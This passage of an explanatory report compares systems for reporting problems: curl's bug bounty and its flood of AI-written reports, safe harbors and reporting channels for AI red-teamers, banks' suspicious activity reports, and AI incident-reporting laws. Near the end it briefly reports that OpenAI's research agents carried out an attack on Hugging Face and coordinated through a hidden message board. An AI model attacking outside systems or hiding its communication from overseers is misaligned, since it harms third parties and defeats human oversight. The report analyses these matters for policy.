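| Great American AI Act draft, if passed | Only if the company seems to break federal AI law | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | A dispute over whether there was a violation |
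| EU directive | Probably, if the engineer works in the EU and the company seems to break the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the AI Office, sometimes the public | A damaged career |

Under current laws, the engineer in California would often do best to look for a commitment the company has broken. If the company's published framework commits it to monitoring tests like this one and it isn't doing so, any employee can report the violation without estimating how many people an escape might kill. A court can also compare the framework with what the company did. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring might have been able to use this route, depending on what OpenAI had promised. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can limit what staff can report by making fewer commitments.

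## Outside researchers who report flaws in software and AI models

Someone who reports a flaw in another organization's software doesn't risk losing a job there. Many organizations pay for such reports through bug bounty programs. But the reports come from strangers, and checking one can take hours from the few people who know the code well. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have published an unusually detailed record of what happened when AI made these reports almost effortless to write.

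curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with about 30 billion installations by the project's own rough estimate. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, has led the project since the 1990s and works on it full time. The other six members of its security team have much less time for it.

### What the rewards bought

In April 2019, curl began offering rewards through HackerOne, a website where researchers report flaws to the organizations that can fix them. A fund called the Internet Bug Bounty later took over the payments. It paid roughly $500 for a minor flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a serious one.

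daniel.haxx.se's *curl bug-bounty stats*, a post on Stenberg's blog, covers the first five and a half years. Of 477 reports, 15% described real security flaws, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither. The program paid $84,260, or about $1,220 for each rewarded flaw. Five people found 44 of the 69 rewarded flaws, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, found 25. A filter that drove away those five people would have cost curl most of its true reports.

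The useless reports did little harm in those years because the team could usually reject them within minutes. Stenberg worried more about long, well-written reports that turned out to be wrong, which took much longer to disprove.

### How AI made bad reports expensive to check

A report with a 5% chance of earning $2,500 is worth $125 on average to the person who sends it. Few people will spend two days writing a convincing report for that amount, but if an AI model can write one in five minutes, sending it is an attractive gamble, like sending a weak tip to the SEC.

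*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report that curl received in May 2025. It claimed to reveal a new attack and included output from a debugger, a tool programmers use to watch a program run. The report named a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report.

By early July 2025, about 20% of the year's reports of flaws in curl were obvious AI-written junk, and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be true, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Three or four members of the curl team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could take up all of it. The team received two reports in an average week, but eight in one week in July.

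If three or four people each spend an hour checking a report, each report takes about 3.5 hours of work. When 15% of reports are true, the team spends about 23 hours checking reports for every real flaw it finds. When 5% are true, it spends 70 hours.

Stenberg ended the rewards on January 31, 2026. By then the program had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, but the share of reports that were confirmed had fallen from above 15% in earlier years to below 5%. He hoped people would stop inventing flaws if they could no longer earn money from them.

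Money was probably only part of the cause of curl's flood of reports. Stenberg acknowledged on daniel.haxx.se that HackerOne had compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly. At a conference talk he gave in February 2026, an audience member described a 600% rise in such reports at a project that had never paid for any. Rewards alone therefore don't cause a flood, and one can happen without them, though they may have made curl's worse.

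### Whether ending the rewards helped

Four days after the rewards ended, Stenberg wrote that the change might not make much difference, but later in February, daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) described a substantial drop in reports. However, curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Stenberg thought some senders might not have found the new address. On March 1, curl returned to HackerOne without bringing back the rewards.

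By late April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were true, according to daniel.haxx.se. When someone asked what curl had done to improve the quality of the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

If curl received 100 reports over some period of 2025 and 200 over a similar period of 2026, the number of real flaws reported would have risen from fewer than five to about 31. Better AI tools can explain that increase, but ending the rewards can't, because it gave nobody a new reason to look for flaws. In December 2025, while curl was still paying, Stenberg (2025) wrote in his newsletter that people had used AI tools to find all three of the flaws then awaiting publication. By April, more than 20 other open-source projects had told him that they too were getting more reports of decent quality.

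Ending the rewards may still have kept careless reporters away. In the example, the number of reports that did not describe a security flaw would have risen from about 95 to 169. According to Stenberg's later figures, about 43% of reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs. That would be 86 of the 169, leaving 83 useless reports. There might have been many more of these if a lucky guess could still earn $2,500.

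The two causes can't be separated in curl's record, because the rewards ended just as the tools were improving. A comparison with similar projects that kept paying would help, but Stenberg (2026) noted in his newsletter that the Internet Bug Bounty had also stopped making payments by April. Curl would have needed another source of money to keep its rewards.

Curl doesn't seem to have lost many true reports by ending the rewards. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 flaws that year, according to Stenberg, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. The 81 come from all sources, including formal reviews of the code, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

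Some people who find flaws have reasons to report them besides rewards. Aisle, a company with its own AI tools for finding flaws, reported 35 of the flaws curl has published, more than any other group or person. Finding many flaws in famous software is presumably good advertising. A little-known project might lose more than curl by ending its rewards.

### When most reports point to real problems

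By mid-April 2026, curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average, or about eight a week. At 3.5 hours each, checking them would take about 29 hours a week, roughly four times the seven hours a week in the first half of 2025, even though the checking time per real flaw had fallen to about a third of its earlier level.

Each real flaw also brings more work, because someone has to write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish a warning to users. True alarms therefore take up at least as much of reviewers' time as false ones. Stenberg (2026) called the good reports a better load to suffer under, "but a load it is". In May, daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reported that Stenberg was working more than his usual 50 hours a week and that his wife was worried about his hours for the first time.

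The team then stopped accepting reports for all of July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg said the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and resumed work they had neglected. No company bought a support contract to cover the month, so he concluded that commercial users weren't worried.

The danger of such a break is that a serious report may have to wait. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If Tong had sent the report on July 1, nobody would have read it for a month. Curl has published about three flaws this serious since 2021. At that rate, the chance of one arriving in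 any given month is about 4%, though it is probably higher now that people find flaws faster.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help check and fix them. More than 90% of the reports in recent years were about flaws not serious enough to require secrecy under this policy. Attackers can now read about these flaws before users receive the fix, which Stenberg accepts because the flaws are not very dangerous. He would like to dismiss more of the trivial ones, but if curl refuses to list a real flaw in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, another organization can.

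### Why expert reports also have a low confirmed share

In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search important open-source software for flaws. The project had asked to join the service. Its maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
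| Completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

In this batch, 11% of the claims were security flaws and 91% were real faults of some kind. An earlier scan in May, using Anthropic's Mythos model, had produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team accepted one. Across the two scans, six of 50 claims (12%) held up as security flaws. Nobody sent these reports to earn a reward, so a low share of confirmed flaws doesn't prove that reporters are greedy or careless. AI tools often find a real fault and then exaggerate how dangerous it is.

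The exaggeration matters because curl's team puts security reports ahead of everything else. An ordinary bug can wait, but the same bug reported as a vulnerability interrupts several people at once. Reporters lose nothing by choosing the more alarming label. When curl paid for reports, a critical flaw could also earn them up to $10,000, and Stenberg joked that this was why they called every flaw critical.

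The confirmed share also depends on how strict the team is. Curl's maintainers raised their standard for minor flaws in the autumn of 2026, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

### What a refundable deposit would do

Many people have suggested that curl charge for each report and return the money if the report is true. Let R be the reward, D the deposit and p the chance that the report is right. A reporter who cares only about money will submit it if the expected reward exceeds the expected loss:

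p × R > (1 − p) × D

The deposit therefore deters the report if D is greater than p × R / (1 − p). For a reward of $2,500 and a 5% chance of being right, the threshold is about $132. With a deposit of that size, a careful researcher with a 50% chance of being right would still expect to gain $1,184. The deposit replaces the effort that deterred careless reporters before AI could write their reports.

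It seems fair for curl to return deposits for ordinary bugs too, because those reports are useful, but the deposit would then have to be higher. If 5% of a careless reporter's submissions were security flaws and 20% were ordinary bugs, the reporter would lose the deposit only 75% of the time, so the deposit would have to exceed $167.

A deposit deters only people who know they are probably wrong. Stenberg thinks many people who send bad reports believe they are helping, because AI marketing has misled them. Someone who thinks an AI-written report has an even chance of being right would submit it unless the deposit exceeded $2,500. Losing the first deposit might teach that person to be more careful, but the team would already have spent time checking the report.

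Stenberg has other reasons for refusing to charge, though he has not ruled out a fee forever. He thinks a fee would be hostile coming from a project that wants to be open to everyone, and that it would keep away some people who had found real flaws. A sum that a Swedish programmer would hardly notice could be a week's wages elsewhere. Taking payments from many countries would also mean handling refunds, disputed charges and complaints, and in 2025 neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for doing so.

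The case for a deposit is weaker now that curl pays nothing for reports. People who only want money already have no reason to report, so a deposit isn't needed to deter them. It would mainly burden volunteers and companies looking for publicity. A deposit makes more sense for a project that wants to keep paying rewards.

### Bans, reputation scores and proof

Curl tried several filters that involved no money. It required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned people who sent AI-written junk, but they could open a new account the next day. Stenberg also ridiculed bad reports in public, which helped a little but not enough.

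HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report as baseless. That matters to someone who has spent years building up a score, but a newcomer can abandon the account and open another. The penalty is therefore weakest for newcomers, who probably send most of the bad reports. A minimum account age or a limit on reports from new accounts would make it less useful to start again, and Stenberg listed both among the features he wanted. Either measure would also delay an honest newcomer who had found a flaw.

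A declaration of AI use would now be useless. Stenberg says that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months. If curl had rejected every report that involved AI, it would have rejected all the true ones.

Asking for proof has become more practical. In the report with the fake debugger output, AI had made invented evidence look convincing, but recent reports often include a short program that the team can run to trigger the fault. Running it confirms only that the fault exists, so the team still has to judge whether anyone could use the fault to do harm. AI tools make most of their mistakes in that judgment.

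Proposed changes to curl's code go through a stricter filter than security reports do. About 200 automated jobs build and test curl with each change, and the maintainers don't have to look at the change until it passes. For this reason, Stenberg has had much less trouble with bad code than with bad reports. A similar system for security reports could automatically run the reporter's program and return the report if nothing happened, though running strangers' code would require a well-isolated computer.

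curl's current policy also lists problems that the team does not count as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks and most crashes. Reporters can check the list before they write, and the team can reject a report by pointing to it. The policy asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in a long AI-written text. That takes an honest reporter a few minutes, and it forces the reporter to understand the claim.

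### Researchers who risk their accounts

Testing an AI model for flaws can require breaking the company's terms. For example, to find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it to, and the terms usually forbid such requests.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its product could reproduce copyrighted images. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked the credit cards and email addresses of people it had suspended.

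Researchers also feared lawsuits. An American anti-hacking law lets companies sue people who use their computers in unauthorized ways, and a copyright law lets them sue people who bypass technical protections. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who tricks a chatbot. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

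This evidence comes largely from the researchers' own experience and informal talks with colleagues, and the companies had an interest in stopping some of the work. But Longpre and colleagues note that their sample leaves out anyone the risks had already deterred, so it may understate the problem. Because some researchers chose milder tests to avoid trouble, the most dangerous behavior may have received the least attention.

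Outside researchers take on risk when they start looking for a flaw, before they have anything to report. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in one month out of four, and each month of testing carries a 5% chance of a suspension that would cost $20,000 in lost work. That risk costs the researcher $1,000 a month on average, or $4,000 for each flaw found, which a $2,500 bounty would not cover.

Suspensions also deter honest researchers more than criminals. A university researcher uses a real name and may depend on the account for several projects, while a criminal can use a false name and loses little when the company closes the account. Curl's bans on careless reporters failed for the same reason.

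### What a safe harbor promises

A safe harbor is a company's promise not to punish people who follow its rules for research. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer a legal safe harbor and a technical one. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and would treat their tests as authorized. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts, offer an appeal if it did, and restore any account it had suspended by mistake.

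In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details secret for an agreed time, usually 90 days. A company can't waive criminal law, so researchers could still face charges, for example if they made an image generator produce illegal pictures.

Several companies had safe harbors in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the protection weak for a researcher who has embarrassed the company. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, but exactly which tests this covered remained unclear.

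The main objection to protecting these researchers is that criminals could pose as them. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who misused a model or hid a flaw would lose it. This works for lawsuits, because a court can look at the evidence afterward. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking how to make a nerve agent has to decide quickly whether to cut them off.

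For that reason, the proposal would let universities and nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The institution would risk its reputation, much as someone who puts down a deposit when reporting a problem risks losing it, and an honest researcher would give up almost nothing. But independent researchers such as Southen may have no institution to vouch for them and would then have to rely on appeals. In 2024, the proposal found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies it examined.

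### Where to send a flaw in an AI model

Researchers who find a flaw may not know whom to tell. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. How often the policies accepted a report depended on the kind of flaw:

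| Kind of flaw | How often it was in scope |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 80% |
| Prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads) | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 17% |

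Companies were most willing to hear about flaws that threatened their own property or resembled ordinary security problems, but most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined involved harmful content. It is easy to defend excluding hallucinations from bounty programs, because any user can produce one and the reports would be endless, but harder to defend excluding jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. Some companies have a separate channel for problems with their models, which may accept flaws the bounty excludes, but researchers who use it may not have the bounty's legal protection.

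Even companies with a reporting channel may not respond. Piao and colleagues describe researchers who found that a single invisible change to a text could fool several companies' language models. The researchers reported the flaw to the companies but received little response, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time. Curl's volunteers, by contrast, answered each of the first 477 reports they received within 24 hours.

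Reporting a flaw that affects several companies also takes a lot of work, because each company has its own form and rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for flaws in AI models and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. It also called for disclosure programs that cover more than security flaws and include legal safe harbors.

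A shared system could save receivers work too. If five researchers find the same jailbreak and each reports it to eight companies, the companies receive 40 reports about one flaw. A central office would receive five and could merge them into one. The curl project already gets very similar reports from people using similar AI tools, so duplicates will probably become more common. The office would need excellent security, because its files would list unfixed flaws.

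### Whether easier reporting would flood AI companies

Curl's experience suggests that AI companies would receive many weak reports if they protected researchers, accepted jailbreaks and paid for them. Anyone who gets an objectionable answer from a chatbot could report it within a minute. A safe harbor alone is less likely than a bounty to attract weak reports, because it protects people who want to test models without giving anyone a new reason to send a guess.

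Jailbreaks should also be easier to check than faults in curl, because the researcher can supply the exact prompt and software can send it to the model again. The company would need to send it several times, since models often answer the same prompt differently. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time, ten attempts would all fail in about 35% of cases. For a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the company would need 29 attempts, which software can make in minutes. The company would also need to test the version of the model that the researcher used, since an update can make a true report look false.

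Rerunning the prompt would filter out reports of things that never happened, the kind that took up so much of the curl team's time in 2025. Someone would still have to judge whether the model's answer could help a person do harm. For a question about nerve agents, that might take a chemist, and few companies are likely to have many chemists available to read reports.

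## Banks' duty to report suspicious transactions

Unlike curl's reporters, who could stay silent, American banks must tell the government about customers they suspect of crime. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for failing to report, but not for reporting an innocent customer. Reporting therefore often costs a bank less than staying silent, and banks and other financial businesses send the government more than four million reports a year.

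### From a flagged payment to a report

Banks' reports are mainly meant to catch money laundering, moving money in ways that hide its criminal origin. Banks send them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000, however innocent it looks. They must also file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that it breaks certain rules (FinCEN, 2025). One of those rules forbids customers from splitting up cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 report.

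Software first compares payments with fixed rules and with each customer's usual behavior. Suppose a café that normally deposits $4,000 in cash a week deposits $9,500 on Monday, $9,300 on Tuesday and $9,800 on Wednesday. The software raises an alarm, and an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a festival that brought in extra customers. If nothing explains the deposits, the bank's staff write up the facts and file a suspicious activity report (SAR). They normally have 30 days from noticing the activity to file it, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. They are not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

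Bank analysts dismiss most alerts. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by a group that lobbies for large banks, found that the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. FinCEN has estimated that a SAR takes 1.98 hours, but the institute's members put the average at 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The banks have an interest in a high figure, and the two estimates may count different work. If an hour of work costs $100, a SAR costs about $200 by FinCEN's estimate and $2,100 by the banks'.

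Even the higher cost is small next to the fines. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists over $1.3 billion in penalties, nearly all of it from TD Bank. Suppose a bank would pay $10 million for failing to report a transaction that later proved criminal. Filing a $2,100 report is cheaper whenever the chance of that fine is above about one in 4,800, so the bank has good reason to report transactions that its staff think are almost certainly innocent. Regulators call this defensive filing.

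### How larger fines can make reports worthless

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, worked out what such fines do to the information in the reports. The model has five steps:

1. A customer makes a transaction, which has a small chance of being money laundering.
2. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it sees a signal, high or low, that is usually right but never certain.
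3. The bank decides whether to report, which also costs it something.
4. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and decides how hard to investigate. A higher chance of finding the truth costs more, and the cost rises faster than the chance does.
5. If the government finds laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 900 of the laundering transactions and 9,900 innocent ones. If the bank reports only these, it files 10,800 reports, 8.3% of which are about actual laundering. Of the 89,200 transactions it doesn't report, only 0.11% are laundering.

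In the model, the government does best to investigate each transaction with effort proportional to the chance that it is laundering. Suppose this gives the government a 50% chance of finding the truth about a reported transaction. Its chance for an unreported transaction is then only 0.67%. The government catches 450 of the launderers the bank reported and perhaps one of the others.

The bank will also report a transaction with a low signal if

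q × I × F > c

where q is the chance that the transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the government would find out, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report. With q at 0.11%, I at 0.67% and a report costing $100, the bank starts to report everything once the fine exceeds about $13 million. The government then receives 100,000 reports, and 1% of them are true, the same share as among all transactions. A report no longer helps it choose whom to investigate. The effort that 1% justifies gives the government only a 6% chance of finding the truth about each transaction.

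Fines can also be too low. If monitoring costs $50 a transaction, a bank facing a fine below about $1 million would rather risk the fine than monitor and report as the government wants.

| Fine for silence | What the bank does | Laundering found, out of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Doesn't monitor or report | 60 |
| $1 million to $13 million | Reports only high signals | about 451 |
| Above $13 million | Reports everything | 60 |

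The highest fines therefore catch no more launderers than very low ones, and the bank wastes money on monitoring and reporting as well.

Takáts also found that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government puts more effort into investigating more harmful crimes, including those that banks didn't report, so the same fine gives banks a stronger reason to report. If laundering did 50% more harm, the fine at which the bank reports everything would drop from $13 million to about $9 million. When the United States raised fines after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, it may have done the opposite of what the model implies it should.

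### A fee for each report

Takáts's simplest remedy is to lower the fines. He also suggests a safe harbor, under which regulators would promise not to fine a bank for a certain period if it had a good reporting record. His third proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report, because every needless report makes the others less informative and a bank has no reason to care about that effect. The government could return the money to the industry, so that the fee would discourage needless reports without making banks poorer on average.

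The fee matters more as reports become cheaper to write. In the example, if software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, a fine of $1.3 million, rather than $13 million, would be enough to make the bank report everything. At $5 a report, no fine would work, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. A $95 fee on each report would restore the original range of workable fines. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to guarantee more SARs, "not necessarily better and fewer" ones.

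The fee would apply to true and false reports alike, unlike the refundable deposit that people suggested to curl. To refund the fee for true reports, the government would have to find out which reports were true, and it never investigates most of them.

Three of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Takáts treats banks as honest informants, but TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money. Lowering fines for a bank like that might reduce its reporting of real crime. The model also leaves out the harm false reports do to customers and the possibility that launderers change their plans when banks report more. Including either would change which fine is best for society.

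Takáts's most important assumption is that the government learns nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. Real reports contain names, amounts and a written account. An investigator who already suspects someone can search for that name, and a million useless reports about other people hardly hinder the search. Takáts's argument applies when the government treats reports as tips and has to pick a few to pursue, but it is much weaker when investigators use them as a database.

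### Why competing banks may report too little

Besides fines, compliance costs and competition influence banks. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) examines banks that share the same risky customers and could catch more crime by pooling what they know. A bank that flags a customer pays for the extra compliance work and may lose the customer to a rival, while the other banks share the benefit of the warning. Each bank therefore has a reason to understate the risk it sees ("compliance moral hazard"), and stronger competition makes this worse.

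In the paper's system, banks don't share customer records. Each trains a detection model on its own data and sends the model's settings to a coordinator, which combines them. A bank can distort what it sends, so a law that requires sharing doesn't guarantee honest information. Ni and colleagues simulated the system with 1.4 million artificial transactions and measured the benefit to society as a share of the best achievable result:

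| Arrangement | Share of the best achievable result |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 54% |
| Mandatory sharing | 56% |
| Sharing with rewards for accuracy | 87% |

In theory, sharing without the right incentives can do more harm than no sharing, which is the "backfiring mandate" in the paper's title. But in this simulation, the mandate did slightly better than having no mandate.

The rewards depend on a score given to each bank's estimates after the truth comes out, using a rule that gives a bank its highest expected score when it reports what it believes. One such rule gives a bank 1 point minus the square of its error. A bank that believes a payment has a 10% chance of being criminal expects 0.91 points if it reports 10%, 0.90 if it reports zero, and 0.75 if it reports 50%. The rule therefore penalizes both hiding and exaggerating the risk, whereas a fine for silence penalizes only hiding it.

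A probability also gives the government more information than a yes or no, which removes the central weakness in Takáts's model. But computing the scores requires finding out whether each payment was criminal. This is known in advance for artificial data, but with real SARs the government would have to investigate a random sample of payments, including some that every bank considered safe.

### Whether the extra reports tell investigators anything

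American businesses filed fewer than 700,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2004 and over 2.1 million in 2018, according to ABA Banking Journal (2019). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives over 4.1 million for 2025, up 8% from the year before. FinCEN's annual review gives a higher count, 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, but slower growth, from 4.3 million three years earlier. Some of the long-term rise comes from extending the duty to businesses such as casinos and money transmitters, and some probably comes from more fraud.

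Takáts thought early American figures fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and the number of prosecutions doesn't show how useful each report was.

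Studies from Italy disagree. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections with banks that had none. Inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied the years after Italy began to rely more on banks' own judgment in 2009. It concluded that false alarms probably rose and missed cases fell, though it inferred the fall from a model rather than observing it.

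Both findings could be right. In Takáts's model, pressure improves the reports of a bank that isn't looking for suspicious transactions but worsens those of a bank that is already careful. An inspection may get a lax bank to start looking, while a general fear of blame makes all the others file more reports.

Nobody has a good figure for the share of SARs that investigators use. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the typical bank that kept records received follow-up questions from law enforcement on 4% of its SARs. That figure leaves out reports that investigators read without having questions. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programs show that about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of all SARs, named people under investigation, but many other agencies use SARs too.

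FinCEN says it can't give banks comprehensive feedback because it doesn't know how other agencies use the reports, according to CU Collaborate's *GAO*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department's first statistics on their use left out two agencies that track some uses. FinCEN advertises effectiveness above 90%, but that figure is only the share of surveyed users who said they valued the data, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. The users don't pay for the reports, so they have little reason to want fewer.

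### Whether an unused report may matter later

Law enforcement agencies oppose cuts in reporting, as American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* notes. The best argument for their position is that nobody can tell in advance which report will matter. A report of a strange payment may be of no use until the police arrest the person who made it, perhaps years later, and then it may lead them to an account they didn't know about.

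Figures from the tax authority's criminal investigators support this. About 10% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a SAR, but in about 71%, someone had filed a SAR on a main subject. The investigators mostly use SARs to learn more about people they are already investigating, so a report can be valuable even if nobody follows it up when it arrives.

The cash reports give a rough idea of how often old records become useful. GAO found that from 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of the cash reports in FinCEN's search system that businesses had filed during that decade, though many had been there for years. SARs are probably more useful because someone at the bank thought the activity was odd.

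SARs can be worthwhile even if few are used. If 4% prove useful and each costs a bank $2,100, each useful report costs $52,500, which could be well worth it in a case against a drug cartel. Defensive reports can cost far more than this average for each useful one. If a bank files another 1,000 reports on transactions it considers almost certainly innocent and only one proves useful, the bank spends $2.1 million to produce that one, and the government holds financial details about hundreds of people who did nothing wrong.

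### Easier rules for banks

The government now partly agrees with its critics. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, said in September 2025 that the system often overwhelms law enforcement with suspicious activity reports that aren't useful, according to Orrick's *Treasury's Hurley favors a less burdensome, outcome-based compliance process* (2025).

The next month, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that deposits near $10,000 don't require a SAR unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the cash report. They also said banks don't have to separately review a customer after each SAR to see if the activity has continued, or write down why they decided not to file. None of this had ever been legally required, but many banks had treated FinCEN's earlier suggestions as requirements. The last clarification may matter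 most, because staff will report more if they have to justify in writing a decision not to report but never have to justify a report.

FinCEN (2026) proposed in April letting banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. Once a bank had set up a proper program, regulators would generally reserve major action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN accepts in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. A single missed transaction would rarely lead to a fine, which brings the proposal close to Takáts's safe harbor. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described them as proposals in late October.

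Regulators still impose large fines for deliberate violations. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its second penalty against the firm. Banks may therefore keep filing reports defensively until they see how regulators treat an honest mistake.

Congress could also raise the $5,000 minimum for a SAR. According to GAO, FinCEN calculated that doubling it would have cut 2018 filings by 21%. A higher minimum would be easy to apply, but it would exclude small suspicious payments along with innocent ones, and criminals could learn to stay below it. None of these changes includes a fee for each report.

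### What AI developers must report

AI developers now have reporting duties too. California's SB 53, which also protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty concerns what models do, so it doesn't cover the threatening users whom OpenAI refers to the police.

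The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines for signatories, counted from when they learn that their model was involved in the incident.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
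| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

All of these legal deadlines are slow compared with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out in less than a week. OpenAI's promise to pause suspicious activity within 30 minutes of notifying staff is much faster, but it is voluntary. The legal deadlines are better suited to helping officials learn from an incident than to stopping it.

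SB 53's definition of an incident seems more likely to produce too few reports than too many, because nearly every kind of incident counts only after it has caused harm. Lawmakers added the harm requirement for several kinds of incident while amending the bill, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

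Under the law, a near miss counts only if it is a serious case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify. Nobody was hurt, and it isn't obvious that agents that passed notes on a hidden message board were deceiving OpenAI in the legal sense. The attack fits the EU code's "serious cybersecurity breach" more easily, though it is less clear how far the European rules apply to a research model that OpenAI never released.

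Developers' incentives also differ from banks'. A bank that files a SAR protects itself by reporting a customer, whereas a developer that files an incident report describes its own failure and may invite an investigation, a lawsuit or a delay to its next model. Suppose a developer thinks an incident has a 20% chance of meeting the legal definition and that officials have a 10% chance of finding out. The expected penalty for not reporting it under SB 53 is then at most $20,000, less than the developer might spend on lawyers to prepare the report. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which reduces the risk of filing but doesn't remove it.

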